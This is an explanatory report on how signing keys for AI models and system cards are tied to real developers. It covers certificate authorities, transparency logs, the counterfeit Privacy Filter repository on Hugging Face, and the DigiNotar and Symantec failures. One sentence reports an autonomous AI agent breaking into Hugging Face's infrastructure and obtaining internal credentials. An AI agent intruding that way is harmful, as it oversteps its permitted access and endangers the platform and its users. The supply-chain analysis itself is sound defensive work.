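# Tying signing keys to real AI developers: certificate authorities, webs of trust and transparency logs

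## What a signature on a model or a report proves

A digital signature is a short piece of data that the holder of a secret key computes from a file, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. If the check succeeds, the file is exactly the one that the key's holder signed. Software makers have long signed their programs this way, and AI developers have begun to sign models. In April 2025, Google announced the first stable version of an open-source library for signing models, developed with the chip maker NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. The method works on any file, so a developer can also sign a system card (its published report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards), and an outside auditor can sign an audit report.

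The check doesn't show who holds the key. Anyone can make a key pair in about a second and label it with any name. Connecting a key to a developer takes a *binding*, which is a separate claim, backed by somebody, that the public key belongs to that developer. Certificate authorities, endorsements among programmers, public logs and company credentials all supply bindings, and they fail in different ways. The practical question is whether a regulator, or a business that builds on someone else's model, could rely on any of them to tell that a file came from the developer or auditor whose name is on it.

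### Hashes, keys and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, the file's hash. SHA-256, a common choice, always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls a hash function secure when nobody can feasibly find a file that matches a given hash, or two different files with the same hash. The hash can therefore stand in for the file, which is convenient for large AI models. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that model files range from under a gigabyte to more than a terabyte.

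A key pair is two mathematically linked keys. The owner keeps the signing key secret and publishes the public key.

Suppose an invented developer, Larkfield, releases a model as three files of weights, a tokenizer file and a system card. Larkfield signs the release in four steps:

1. It hashes each of the five files and writes the hashes into a list, the *manifest*.
2. It hashes the manifest.
3. It combines the manifest's hash with its signing key to compute the signature.
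4. It publishes the files, the manifest, the signature and its public key.

A user who downloads the release hashes the five files and compares the results with the manifest, then hashes the manifest and uses the public key to check the signature against that hash. If an attacker has changed one weight, the hash of that file no longer matches the manifest. If the attacker has also rewritten the manifest to match, the signature no longer matches the manifest's hash. The attacker would need Larkfield's signing key to make a new signature that verifies with Larkfield's public key.

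NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) approves three signature methods. One of them, RSA, can be worked by hand with small numbers. Suppose Larkfield's public key is the pair n = 33 and e = 3, its signing key is d = 7, and the manifest's hash is 4. Larkfield computes 4^7 = 16,384 and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. The user computes 16^3 = 4,096, divides by 33 and gets remainder 4, which matches the hash. If somebody had altered the manifest so that its hash was 5, the user would still get 4 from the signature and would see the mismatch. Finding d from the public key requires the prime factors of n, which are easy to find for 33 (3 and 11). Real RSA keys use an n of more than 600 digits, well beyond any such number that anyone has publicly factored. Real systems also put the hash into a fixed format before signing it.

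In a simpler scheme, the producer and the verifier share one secret. *Modelstamp* (2026), a paper on checking model files before loading them, offers this as an option but notes that anyone who holds the secret can generate valid evidence as well as check it. That may be acceptable inside one company, but in a public release it would let every user forge evidence.

### Four questions that a valid signature seems to answer

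Software tends to report the result of all this as a single word, such as "verified". That word can stand for an answer to any of four quite different questions:

1. Are the bytes unaltered since somebody signed them? Hashing answers this.
2. Which key signed them? The public-key arithmetic answers this, with near certainty so long as the signing key has stayed secret.
3. Whose key is it? No arithmetic answers this, and somebody has to vouch.
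4. Is the content true, or safe to run? Here a signature is no help at all.

NIST makes the same distinction. It defines signature *verification* as the mathematical check, and *validation* as that check plus a set of assurances, including that the claimed signatory owns the key pair. Without that assurance, NIST notes, forging a signature only requires falsely claiming an identity. It gives the example of a person who signs a message with a working key pair, so the signature passes verification, but claims that the signatory was the President of the United States.

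A signature can show whose key signed the content without showing whether the content is any good, and that gap matters just as much in practice. Google argues for signing on the assumption that nobody has compromised the infrastructure that trained the model. If an attacker tampers with the weights before the developer signs them, the signature will be valid for the tampered weights. An auditor can likewise put a valid signature on a careless audit. A signature also stays valid after a better version comes out, so a download site could serve Larkfield's previous model, including its flaws, with a signature that passes every check.

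Many people who run models on their own machines use a quantized copy, compressed by storing each weight in fewer bits, rather than the file the developer released. A third party usually makes this copy. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) looked at the 200 most-downloaded repositories of such copies on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and could score 198 of them. None of the 198 recorded enough about how the publisher had made the copy for an outsider to repeat the conversion from the record and compare the bytes. For four repositories that did disclose most of their inputs, Liu and Tsai supplied two missing settings and reproduced seven of eight compressed files exactly. But a user who has only the published information cannot do this, and a signature from the converter does not make up for the missing information, because a converter who has planted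 a backdoor can sign the result as validly as an honest one.

Knowing whose key it is therefore answers only one of the four questions. This report focuses on that question and covers the other three only where they affect it.

### Four kinds of name

"Larkfield" could refer to several things, and binding a key to one of them does not bind it to the others. It could be an account on a platform such as Hugging Face or GitHub, which decides who gets the name. It could be an internet domain, which belongs to whoever registered it and keeps paying for it. It could be shorthand for a person, perhaps the engineer who runs releases. Or it could be a company with a number and an address in a government register.

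Badges make it easy to confuse control of a domain or account with proof of identity. An organisation only has to prove that it controls a domain for GitHub to show the word "Verified" on its profile. GitHub's documentation page, *Verifying or approving a domain for your organization*, presents this as a way to confirm the organisation's identity. Evaluation Cards, a site that collects AI test results, adds a checkmark to results that arrive through a Hugging Face account associated with the organisation. According to its page *Get a verified checkmark*, the checkmark means that the numbers come straight from the source, but it is based on an account name.

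The names usually all lead to the same party, so nobody notices the difference, but in the case of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, they led to different parties. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) sets out the history. Guy Ravine, an entrepreneur with no connection to OpenAI, bought the domain open.ai in March 2015, nine months before OpenAI was founded. His company was called Open Artificial Intelligence, Inc. According to The TMCA's *Will the Real OpenAI Please Stand Up*, open.ai forwarded visitors to openai.com for a while. Anyone who tested the address in a browser during that time would have landed on the real company's site. After ChatGPT succeeded, Ravine launched his own chatbot and image generator on open.ai.

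If Ravine had signed a model in those years, a certificate tying his key to open.ai would have been correct, since he controlled the domain. So would one tying it to Open Artificial Intelligence, Inc. Even federal trademark records would have been a poor guide. From August 2017, the Supplemental Register, a secondary list for names that merely describe a product, showed "Open AI" as Ravine's, while OpenAI had failed to register its own name, partly because Ravine opposed it. Both sides conceded that customers had confused the two.

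The court cancelled Ravine's registration after finding that he had misled the trademark office, and permanently barred him from using the name, according to The Fashion Law's *TL/DR*. His company appealed in August 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Owner of 'open.ai' Domain Appeals Trademark Suit Loss to OpenAI* (2025). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a similar problem in India. A company registered there as Anthropic Softwares Private Limited says it has used the name since 2017 and has asked a court for an injunction, according to Reuters' *US giant Anthropic lands in legal soup over brand name in India*. Company names are unique at most within a single register, whereas domain names are unique worldwide.

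### Who vouches

*Pinning* is the simplest way to establish who owns a key. The verifier gets the developer's public key once through a channel it trusts, stores it, and from then on accepts only that key for that developer. No third party vouches for the key, so this method's security depends on that first delivery and on a safe way to learn of a new key later. NIST allows for this sort of arrangement when it says that a key owner may prove their identity directly to a prospective verifier. For example, a company official could give the developer's key to a regulator in person.

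A *certificate authority* is an organisation that checks a developer's claim to a name and signs a certificate tying that name to the developer's key. The verifier needs no earlier contact with the developer, but it must trust the authority. In practice, it trusts every authority on its *root list*, the authorities that a browser, an operating system or a regulator has accepted in advance.

In a *web of trust*, key holders vouch for one another by signing one another's keys. A verifier starts from a few people whose keys it has checked and whose judgment it trusts, and accepts a stranger's key if a chain of signatures leads from them to that key.

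A *transparency log* is a public record whose operator can add entries but cannot quietly remove them. The log doesn't verify that entries are genuine, but it makes them public, so Larkfield can watch for keys or signatures that somebody has entered under its name. The verifier has to trust that Larkfield or someone else is actually watching. Google recommends Sigstore, a signing service that combines such a log with a login at an *identity provider* (a company that confirms that someone has logged in to a given account). Google asserts that the log makes it impossible to serve different users different models. That seems too strong, because the log lets people detect this only if they check it and it shows all of them the same history.

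Developers can mix these approaches. For example, the Open Source Security Foundation says its model-signing format works with bare key pairs, certificates or Sigstore, so the format doesn't specify who should vouch for the signer.

### How a binding fails

Six kinds of failure serve as the tests for the cases that follow.

- **Impersonation.** Somebody publishes under a name that looks like the developer's, as happened in 2026 with a fake repository for OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. The impostor may sign with a key of its own, or not bother to sign.
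- **A stolen key.** The thief's signatures pass every check until the owner announces that the key is no longer good (*revocation*) and verifiers act on the announcement.
- **A false or mistaken voucher.** An authority or endorser ties the name to the wrong key, through fraud, error or a break-in. NIST describes a less obvious version. If the voucher never asks applicants to prove that they hold the signing key, an impostor can have its own name tied to Larkfield's public key, and then claim Larkfield's signed work.
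- **A dishonest log.** The operator shows the developer a clean record and shows a chosen victim another one that contains a false key. This is a *forked view*.
- **A disputed name.** Two parties both have some real claim to it, as with Ravine and OpenAI, and the voucher has to pick one or certify both.
- **Loss or replacement of a key.** The developer turns up with a new key for an innocent reason. To a verifier that has pinned the old one, this looks just like an attack.

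### Why AI developers are an unusual population

Web certificate authorities serve many millions of domains, and verifiers have never heard of most of the owners. The developers whose checkpoints and system cards a regulator would want to authenticate probably number a few dozen. With so few, methods that would be unworkable for the web, such as exchanging keys in person, become practical, and there is a good chance that someone will notice a false entry in a public log. Redistributed copies add more publishers, however. Liu and Tsai's 198 repositories of compressed copies came from 61 publishers, and a user of one of those copies has to check the publisher's key as well as the original developer's.

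An impostor gains more from a well-known developer's name than from an obscure one. The name also matters more for a model than for an ordinary program because, as Google points out, a model is an uninspectable mass of weights. A careful engineer can read a stranger's source code and judge it, but there is much less to read in weights, so people rely on who made them.

Some of these developers are also in open conflict with governments that might otherwise vouch for them. In late February and early March 2026, the Trump administration labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, told federal agencies to give up its products for good, and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business that had nothing to do with the military, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The court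 found that the Pentagon had acted illegally. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon 2–1 in a case about a separate designation (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Morse thought the full appeals court would probably rehear that case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

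Anthropic's identity is not in question in this dispute. But selling a certificate is doing business, so under the ban as the government first announced it, a certificate authority with a Pentagon contract would have had to choose between that contract and Anthropic as a customer.

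## A counterfeit OpenAI model on Hugging Face, 2026

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. The genuine weights are public on Hugging Face at openai/privacy-filter. Somebody soon uploaded a counterfeit at Open-OSS/privacy-filter, and it reached first place on the site's trending list, as The Hacker News (2026) reported.

HiddenLayer, which had helped Google develop its model-signing library, found malicious code in the counterfeit on May 7. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the counterfeit's model card (the page that describes a model) copied OpenAI's almost word for word, except for the instructions, which told users to download the repository and run a script. On Windows, the script fetched a program that stole passwords, login sessions and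 cryptocurrency wallets. Hugging Face took the repository down after HiddenLayer reported it.

The copied card still linked to OpenAI's real model card PDF. A cautious reader who followed the link would have found an authentic document about a real model, and might reasonably have felt reassured. But anyone can link to a public PDF, and nothing tied this one to the files beside the copied card. A signature from OpenAI on the PDF would not have helped, because it would have been valid whichever page linked to it. For the reader to detect the counterfeit this way, the PDF would have had to list the hashes of the real model's files, and the reader would have had to compare them with the hashes of the files on the counterfeit page.

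### How it reached first place

The repository collected about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. On the afternoon of the discovery, HiddenLayer called the downloads "likely artificially inflated", and by the next day it was almost certain that both counts were inflated.

The evidence of inflation is better for the likes. HiddenLayer found that of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 504 had names made up of a first name, a last name and three digits, 153 had an adjective, a noun and four digits, and only 10 had anything else. Some of the suspicious accounts also followed another account, anthfu, which had uploaded six repositories with a nearly identical malicious script on April 24. HiddenLayer gave no such breakdown for the downloads, so the evidence there is indirect. Whoever created about 650 fake accounts to add likes probably inflated the download count too.

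In *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face*, Fadilpašić took the download count to mean that more than 240,000 computers had malware on them. That doesn't follow even if every download was real, because the malware worked only on Windows and only if the user ran the script. HiddenLayer did not estimate the number of victims.

Fake popularity is useful because people use popularity to choose models. For *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023), Jiang, Synovic and colleagues interviewed 12 Hugging Face users, and almost all of them said popularity was important. One explained that a model with many downloads could be a good place to start.

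### What an account name establishes

Every model on Hugging Face has a name in two parts, the account and the model, and only the account part is exclusive. The owner of anthfu/DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the six earlier repositories, could therefore put the name of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, after the slash.

A user gets an organisation account by filling in a form, according to Hugging Face's *Managing organizations*. HiddenLayer describes the counterfeit as typosquatting, which usually means registering a misspelling of a well-known name, but "Open-OSS" is not really a misspelling of "openai". OSS is the usual abbreviation for open-source software, so the name sounds like a department OpenAI might have. A filter for near-misspellings of famous names would probably have let it through.

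The account name openai shows that the files came from whoever controls that account. Jiang and colleagues found that in 2022 any member with write permission could change any of an organisation's models, so this could be quite a few people. A user has to learn from somewhere else that the account belongs to the company behind ChatGPT.

An account name can also change hands. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) reports that when an organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone can register the name again. Programs that download a model by name will then fetch whatever the new owner puts there. Usually the downloads fail until the name is registered again, and somebody may notice. But if the old owner has moved its models to another account first, for instance after a merger, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one. An attacker who registers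 the old name breaks the redirect, and users get the attacker's files without any interruption.

Saraf and Balassiano, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tried this on two cloud services, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both offered customers models whose original accounts no longer existed. The researchers registered an abandoned name from each catalogue and uploaded a model with hidden code that connected back to their servers. When they deployed the models, they gained access to the environments running them. They told Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose accounts have disappeared. The researchers also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could claim.

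### Badges and signed commits

Hugging Face offers two further marks of identity. One is a "verified" badge on an organisation's page, which goes with a verified domain name, according to Hugging Face's *Advanced Security*. Replying to KhalidF in *Organization email domain pending verification*, someone who appears to work for Hugging Face wrote that the company reviews these domains before the badge appears. Jiang and colleagues found that 199 of 6,243 organisations (3.19%) had the badge in August 2022.

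Controlling a domain is not the same as being the company people associate with it, as Ravine's ownership of open.ai showed. The counterfeiters were already delivering malware from a domain that imitated a blockchain data service, so they could have afforded another to match Open-OSS and used it to apply for a badge. Hugging Face's reviewers might have refused the badge. Neither HiddenLayer nor The Hacker News mentions whether the real account or the fake one had a badge.

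The other mark applies to commits, the individual changes that make up a repository's history. Git, the software that records them, lets authors type any name they like. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* points out that anyone can make a commit as Elon Musk. To guard against this, users can sign their commits and upload the matching public key to their Hugging Face account, and the site then labels the commits "Verified". The label ties a commit to an account but doesn't show which person or organization is behind the account.

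Outsiders also have trouble repeating the check. In the forum thread *Location of Public GPG Keys*, a user asked where to find other people's public keys and was told that Hugging Face had no such feature. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the company's engineers declined the researchers' request for the keys. Users therefore have to trust that Hugging Face's label is correct. The paper also notes that a repository can mix signed and unsigned commits, which weakens the guarantee for the whole repository.

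The label and the badge, like the account names, are only as reliable as the platform's security. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure and obtained several internal credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company found no evidence that the intruder had tampered with public models.

Hugging Face has made accounts harder to hijack. Since June 2026, developers have been able to publish from an automated build system without storing a secret token there that a thief could steal, as Hugging Face's *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026) explains. This protects OpenAI's existing account, but Open-OSS could use the same feature.

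### How many people sign

Very few models were signed in the years for which there are counts. In August 2022, Jiang and colleagues copied the histories of 63,182 model repositories and found signed commits in 132 of them (0.21%). Only two of the organisations with verified domains had signed anything.

Schorlemmer and colleagues looked at 2023 and also checked whether the signatures were any good. Of 2.02 million Hugging Face commits, about 1,240 carried a signature, and the site accepted only 296 of those as valid. Without the keys, the researchers could not tell what was wrong with the rest. One innocent possibility is that many of the signers never uploaded theirs. They made the same measurements at three other registries, sites that distribute software packages:

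| Registry | What it distributes | Signed in 2023 | Valid, of those signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Java packages | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub | Container images | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI | Python packages | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face | AI models | 0.06% | 23.9% |

Maven Central is the only one of the four that requires signatures. Docker Hub has a perfect score because its signing tool doesn't upload bad signatures. Famous attacks seem to have made no difference to signing. The researchers found no effect from the 2020 SolarWinds attack, in which intruders reached many organisations through a software supplier. If that pattern holds, the Privacy Filter counterfeit won't persuade many developers to sign, but they would sign if Hugging Face required it.

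These counts are old, and the site has grown a great deal since. Figures for public code in general are much newer. Mockus (2026), in *Claimed or Attested?*, examined 5.87 billion commits in World of Code, a research collection of public git histories, and found signatures on 17.59% of them. Most of those signatures were not made with personal keys, and only 0.74% of the 62.6 million authors had ever signed with one.

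The difference comes from platforms that sign on their users' behalf. When somebody edits a file on GitHub's website, GitHub signs the resulting commit with its own key. That key has signed for 30.4 million author names, and another platform's key has signed for 12.6 million. Together, the two keys account for 95.9% of all author-key pairs. Such a signature shows that the commit went through the platform, but the author's identity still depends on a login.

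Personal keys are also often hard to connect to anybody. Mockus picked 398 at random and looked for their public halves on a key server, a public directory where people can post their keys. The server had 78, and only 39 of those listed an email address that matched the commit's author. A stranger could therefore connect only about one personal key in ten to even an email address this way.

GitHub checks a commit's signature when the commit arrives and stores the result, so the commit stays "Verified" even if the owner later revokes the key. Legitimate old commits therefore keep their label, but so would any commit that a thief signed before the owner revoked the key.

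### Would a signature have helped?

Neither HiddenLayer nor The Hacker News mentions whether OpenAI had signed the real Privacy Filter. Even if it had, and the counterfeit had no signature, a user who found the counterfeit in the trending list and followed the instructions would still have been robbed, because the instructions didn't include checking a signature.

The user's software could not usefully have treated the missing signature as a warning, because hardly anybody signs. Suppose that counterfeiters never sign and that 0.21% of honest repositories are signed, as in 2022. Then 99.79% of honest repositories are unsigned, and finding no signature multiplies the odds that a repository is fake by only 1/0.9979, or about 1.002. If honest publishers signed at Maven Central's rate of 97.1%, a missing signature would multiply the odds by about 34.

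The particular developer's habit matters most, though. If OpenAI signed every release, and the user knew this and had OpenAI's public key, an unsigned Privacy Filter would be an obvious fake. Even then, the checking software would have to reject any file not listed in the manifest. Because the genuine weights are public, the impostor could have copied them along with OpenAI's manifest and signature, and added only the malicious script. The signature would be genuine, and every listed file would match its hash.

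A user this well informed could more easily have noticed that the account was not "openai". The signature becomes more useful than the account name once the file has left Hugging Face or the account has changed owners. The new owner of an abandoned name can upload a new key, and Hugging Face will label the new commits "Verified". A user who had pinned the previous owner's key would see that the signatures no longer matched. A user who had told their software to accept only a specific earlier commit, as Saraf and Balassiano recommend, would also detect the change, because git identifies each commit by a hash.

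Now suppose the impostor signs too, under its own name. It makes a key pair, uploads the public key to the Open-OSS account and signs every commit. Hugging Face correctly labels the commits "Verified", because the files haven't changed since Open-OSS signed them and the key does belong to Open-OSS. The user is worse off than with no signature, because the page now has one more reassuring mark.

Having another party vouch for the signer would not have changed much. A certificate authority could truthfully certify a domain the impostor had bought. A public log would record the signature under the name Open-OSS, so OpenAI would miss it if it watched only for entries under its own name.

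The model card falsely presented the files as OpenAI's work, and the "Verified" label is unrelated to the card's claims. Hugging Face could link the label to those claims by asking publishers to name the original developer in a fixed field and warning users when somebody else had signed. But compressed copies of other developers' models would set off the same warning, and most of the people who make them are presumably honest. The site would have to distinguish "from OpenAI" from "based on OpenAI's model, from somebody else", and users would have to notice which of the two they were seeing.

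A regulator is better placed to spot a counterfeit than someone browsing a trending list, because it knows which developer a file is supposed to come from before opening it and can keep that developer's public key on record. If it received the counterfeit with a valid signature from Open-OSS, the signature would still fail the check against OpenAI's key.

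## Web certificate authorities: DigiNotar, Symantec and public certificate logs

A regulator could have caught the counterfeit Privacy Filter by checking it against OpenAI's public key, but it would first have needed to get the right key. Browsers have the same problem when someone first visits a website, and they rely on certificate authorities to solve it. The authorities' failures are unusually well documented because browser makers investigate them in public and can stop trusting an authority that won't answer questions.

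### How an authority checks a domain

Suppose Larkfield owns the domain larkfield.example and wants a certificate for its website. The CA/Browser Forum (2026), where authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, requires several checks before an authority may issue one. In outline, the process goes like this:

1. Larkfield makes a key pair and sends the authority the public key and the domain name. It signs the request with the new secret key to show that it holds that key.
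2. The authority looks up larkfield.example in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of domains. Larkfield may have left a record there that lists the only authorities it allows to certify its domain. An authority that isn't on the list has to refuse.
3. The authority gives Larkfield a random string to put at an agreed place on its website. Alternatively, it emails a contact listed in Larkfield's DNS records.
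4. The authority repeats its lookups from several places on the internet.
5. The authority signs a certificate that contains the domain, Larkfield's public key, and a start and end date.

Step 4 is fairly new. Attackers had obtained fraudulent certificates by diverting internet traffic, according to SecurityWeek's *New Issuance Requirements Improve HTTPS Certificate Validation*. If the authority checks from only one place, an attacker who can reroute traffic near there can answer in Larkfield's name. Since September 2025, authorities have had to check from at least two remote locations at least 500 kilometres apart, and the minimum number of locations rises to five by December 2026, according to the Swiss authority SwissSign.

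CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of security flaws, warned that certificate authorities accepted emailed approval for a certificate from various addresses at a domain. If a webmail company let a customer register one of those addresses, the customer might be able to buy a certificate for the company's whole domain.

Passing these checks shows only that the applicant controlled the domain at the time.

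### How a browser follows the chain

A root authority doesn't normally sign websites' certificates itself. It signs certificates for intermediate authorities, and they sign certificates for websites, so the root key can stay locked away most of the time. When somebody visits larkfield.example, the server sends the browser both Larkfield's certificate and the intermediate's. The browser then makes four checks:

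1. The first certificate is for larkfield.example and hasn't expired.
2. The signature on it matches the intermediate's public key.
3. The signature on the intermediate's certificate matches the public key of a root authority on the browser's own root list.
4. The server can sign part of the conversation with the secret key that belongs to Larkfield's certificate. This check is necessary because anyone can copy a certificate.

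A browser accepts a root authority because the maker of the browser or operating system put it on a list of trusted authorities; nobody else vouches for it. There are hundreds of root authorities, as Treitz and Künnemann (2026) note in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, and a failure at any one of them can break the system.

### Two companies called Stripe, Inc

For more money, an authority will also check the company behind a domain. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* distinguish *domain-validated* certificates from *organization-validated* ones. A stricter level, *extended validation*, has existed since 2007. It requires the authority to verify that the applicant exists legally and physically and has a business presence, according to The Register's *Google to bury indicator for Extended Validation certs in Chrome* (2019). Browsers used to display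 the company's name in the address bar when a site had an extended validation certificate.

In 2017, the researcher Ian Carroll tested how reliably that name identified a company. The payments company Stripe is a Delaware corporation, so Carroll incorporated another Stripe, Inc in Kentucky and bought an extended-validation certificate for it from the authority Comodo. The incorporation cost $100 and the certificate $77. According to Carroll's account, which Bramus (2018) quotes in *Extended Validation Is Broken*, the work took less than an hour and the certificate was ready about 48 hours after incorporation. Apple's Safari browser then displayed "Stripe, Inc" in place of the web address, as Willison (2017) noted in *12th December 2017*. A criminal could therefore have done the same with any domain.

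Comodo had issued the certificate correctly, because the Kentucky company was real, but revoked it in March 2018. In April another authority, GoDaddy, issued a certificate for the same company and revoked it too. Comodo CA (2018) later apologised for its revocation, since Carroll had made no known attempt to deceive anyone.

The revocations started an argument on Mozilla's security mailing list, in a thread that Hardeman (2018) titled *Sigh. stripe.ian.sh back with EV certificate for Stripe, Inc of Kentucky*. Eric Mill asked why the payments company deserved the certificate more than Carroll's company did. Wayne Thayer of Mozilla answered that the rules require authorities to revoke misleading certificates. Mill replied that this one wasn't misleading, because it described Carroll's company correctly. The certificate was accurate, but most people who saw "Stripe, Inc" in Safari would have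 thought of the payments company. Hardeman suggested that authorities publish each application before issuing a certificate, so that others could object.

The certificate authority DigiCert already had a partial safeguard. Rowley and Hollebeek explain that it compared each request with the extended-validation certificates it had issued before and, if another customer had one for an organisation of the same name, asked that customer to confirm. They admitted that the process for resolving disputes was not well defined. The check also favours whichever company applies first, which may not be the better-known one.

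Safari stopped displaying company names in 2018, and Chrome and Firefox scheduled the same change for September and October 2019, according to Computerworld's *Chrome, Firefox to expunge Extended Validation cert signals*. Chromium, the project behind Chrome, had concluded from its own and others' research that the display did not protect users as intended. Stripe now tells customers to check the web address against a short list of domains, such as stripe.com and link.com.

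CyberScoop reported that Carroll thought any method that ends up giving users a legal entity was "fatally flawed". That seems right for people glancing at an address bar, but too strong for a regulator. An extended-validation certificate also includes where the company is registered, so software that expected a Delaware company would have rejected the one from Kentucky. This check would only work if the regulator knew in advance which company it wanted.

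### DigiNotar, 2011

Unlike Carroll's accurate certificate, the certificates from DigiNotar in July 2011 were false. DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, grew out of a collaboration of notaries and also issued certificates for the Dutch government. *Black Tulip*, by Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012) of the security company Fox-IT, reconstructs the break-in at DigiNotar.

The intruder got into DigiNotar's outer web servers on June 17. The servers that issued certificates were not directly reachable from the internet, but the intruder tunnelled through other machines and reached them on July 1. After some failed attempts, the intruder issued the first false certificate on July 10. DigiNotar noticed the breach on July 19, revoked the false certificates it knew about, and by the end of the month thought it had contained the problem.

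DigiNotar had missed a certificate for \*.google.com, which covers mail.google.com and similar addresses. An attacker used this certificate for weeks to impersonate Google. False DNS answers probably sent users who tried to reach Google to the attacker's server. Their browsers followed the certificate's chain to DigiNotar, found it on the root list and showed no warning. The attacker could then read the traffic and collect passwords. The attack came to light on August 28, when somebody posted the certificate publicly.

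The number of victims can be estimated from DigiNotar's records, because many browsers check with the certificate authority whether a certificate is still valid. These checks came from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. Hoogstraaten and colleagues call this only a very rough guide to the number of victims, since several people can share an address and some old browsers did not make these checks.

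The investigators identified 531 false certificates, but there may well have been more. The intruder had taken over all eight servers that issued certificates and had tampered with the logs, which were stored on the same servers. The investigators also found serial numbers that matched nothing in DigiNotar's official records.

DigiNotar followed good practice by keeping its signing keys in a separate hardware device, but the intruder didn't need to steal them, because anyone who controlled the server could make the device sign anything while a key was active. The intruder could have made certificates with the same serial numbers and dates as genuine ones. Nobody could reliably separate the good certificates from the bad, so browser makers had to reject them all. The company went bankrupt (De Tomas Colatin, *DigiNotar (2011)*).

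Google could not have avoided this by choosing a better authority. Browsers accepted a certificate for any name from any authority on the root list, so each name was only as safe as the weakest authority. Suppose there are 200 authorities, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of a DigiNotar-style break-in each year. The chance of at least one break-in in a year is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%. If browsers accepted only two of the authorities for Google's name, the chance of a break-in at either would be about 0.2%.

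### Symantec, 2015–2018

Symantec was one of the largest certificate authorities, with more than 30% of valid certificates in January 2015. In September 2015, Google learned that one of Symantec's brands had prepared an extended-validation certificate for google.com that Google hadn't requested. No intruder was involved. The certificate turned up in the public certificate logs, where Chrome by then required extended-validation certificates to be recorded, as SecurityWeek reported.

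Symantec said its staff had made such certificates for testing and that it had found 23 of them. Sleevi (2015), a Google engineer, wrote in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* that Google found more in the logs within a few minutes. Symantec looked again and found another 164, covering 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domains nobody had ever registered. Google then required Symantec to log every new certificate from June 2016.

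Symantec had more trouble in January 2017 with one of the four outside companies it had let issue certificates under its authority. The company, CrossCert in Korea, had wrongly issued 127 certificates, according to Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*. Some of these had "test" or a number where the organisation's name should have been. Symantec relied on audits to supervise the four companies, but CrossCert had narrowed the scope of its audit to save money, and Symantec hadn't noticed.

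Google put the number of affected certificates at "at least 30,000", far more than 127, probably because the two figures count different things. Mozilla notes that CrossCert had issued more than 10,000 certificates and the other companies more than 20,000, so Google seems to have counted everything the four had issued. Most of those certificates may have been correct, but nobody could trust the checks behind them.

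Mozilla also found that Symantec had repeatedly signed certificates for a US government certificate authority since 2009. As far as Mozilla could tell, this made browsers accept every certificate in the government's system, although Mozilla had not put that system on its root list. Symantec seems not to have realised this effect until about February 2016. More parties may therefore be able to vouch for a name than the root list suggests.

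Rejecting all of Symantec's certificates at once would have broken a large part of the web, so browser makers did it in stages. According to Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), Chrome would reject the older certificates from April 2018 and the rest from October 2018. The October date was 21 months after the problems at CrossCert became public. In the meantime, Symantec arranged to sell its certificate business to DigiCert.

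### Public logs and hash trees

The logs that exposed Symantec's test certificates are part of *Certificate Transparency*, a system of transparency logs for web certificates. Each log arranges its entries in a *hash tree* so that removing any of them is detectable.

In a log with eight certificates, for example, the operator hashes each one to get h1 to h8. It then hashes these in pairs, combining h1 and h2 into h12 and so on, to get four new hashes. Hashing those in pairs gives h1234 and h5678, and hashing these two together gives a single hash at the top, the *root hash*. The operator signs and publishes the root hash. If anybody alters a certificate, the root hash changes.

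An *inclusion proof* shows that a particular certificate is in the log. Suppose Larkfield's is the third. The operator supplies h4, h12 and h5678, and the verifier does the rest:

1. It hashes Larkfield's certificate to get h3.
2. It hashes h3 with h4 to get h34.
3. It hashes h12 with h34 to get h1234.
4. It hashes h1234 with h5678 and compares the result with the signed root hash.

If the two match, the certificate is in the tree, because nobody can feasibly find other inputs that lead to the same root hash. The verifier needs only three hashes and doesn't have to see the other seven certificates.

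Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A log with 100,000 entries needs at most 17 hashes, because 100,000 lies between 2^16 (65,536) and 2^17 (131,072). Each SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so 17 of them take 544 bytes. Sending the hashes of all 100,000 entries instead would take 3.2 megabytes. For a billion entries, the proof would grow to only 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

A *consistency proof* shows that the operator has only added entries. Suppose somebody saved the root hash, h1234, when the log had four certificates, and the log now has eight. The operator supplies h5678, and the verifier hashes it with the saved h1234. If the result matches the new root hash, the first four certificates are still there, unaltered and in the same order. Some other log sizes require a few more hashes.

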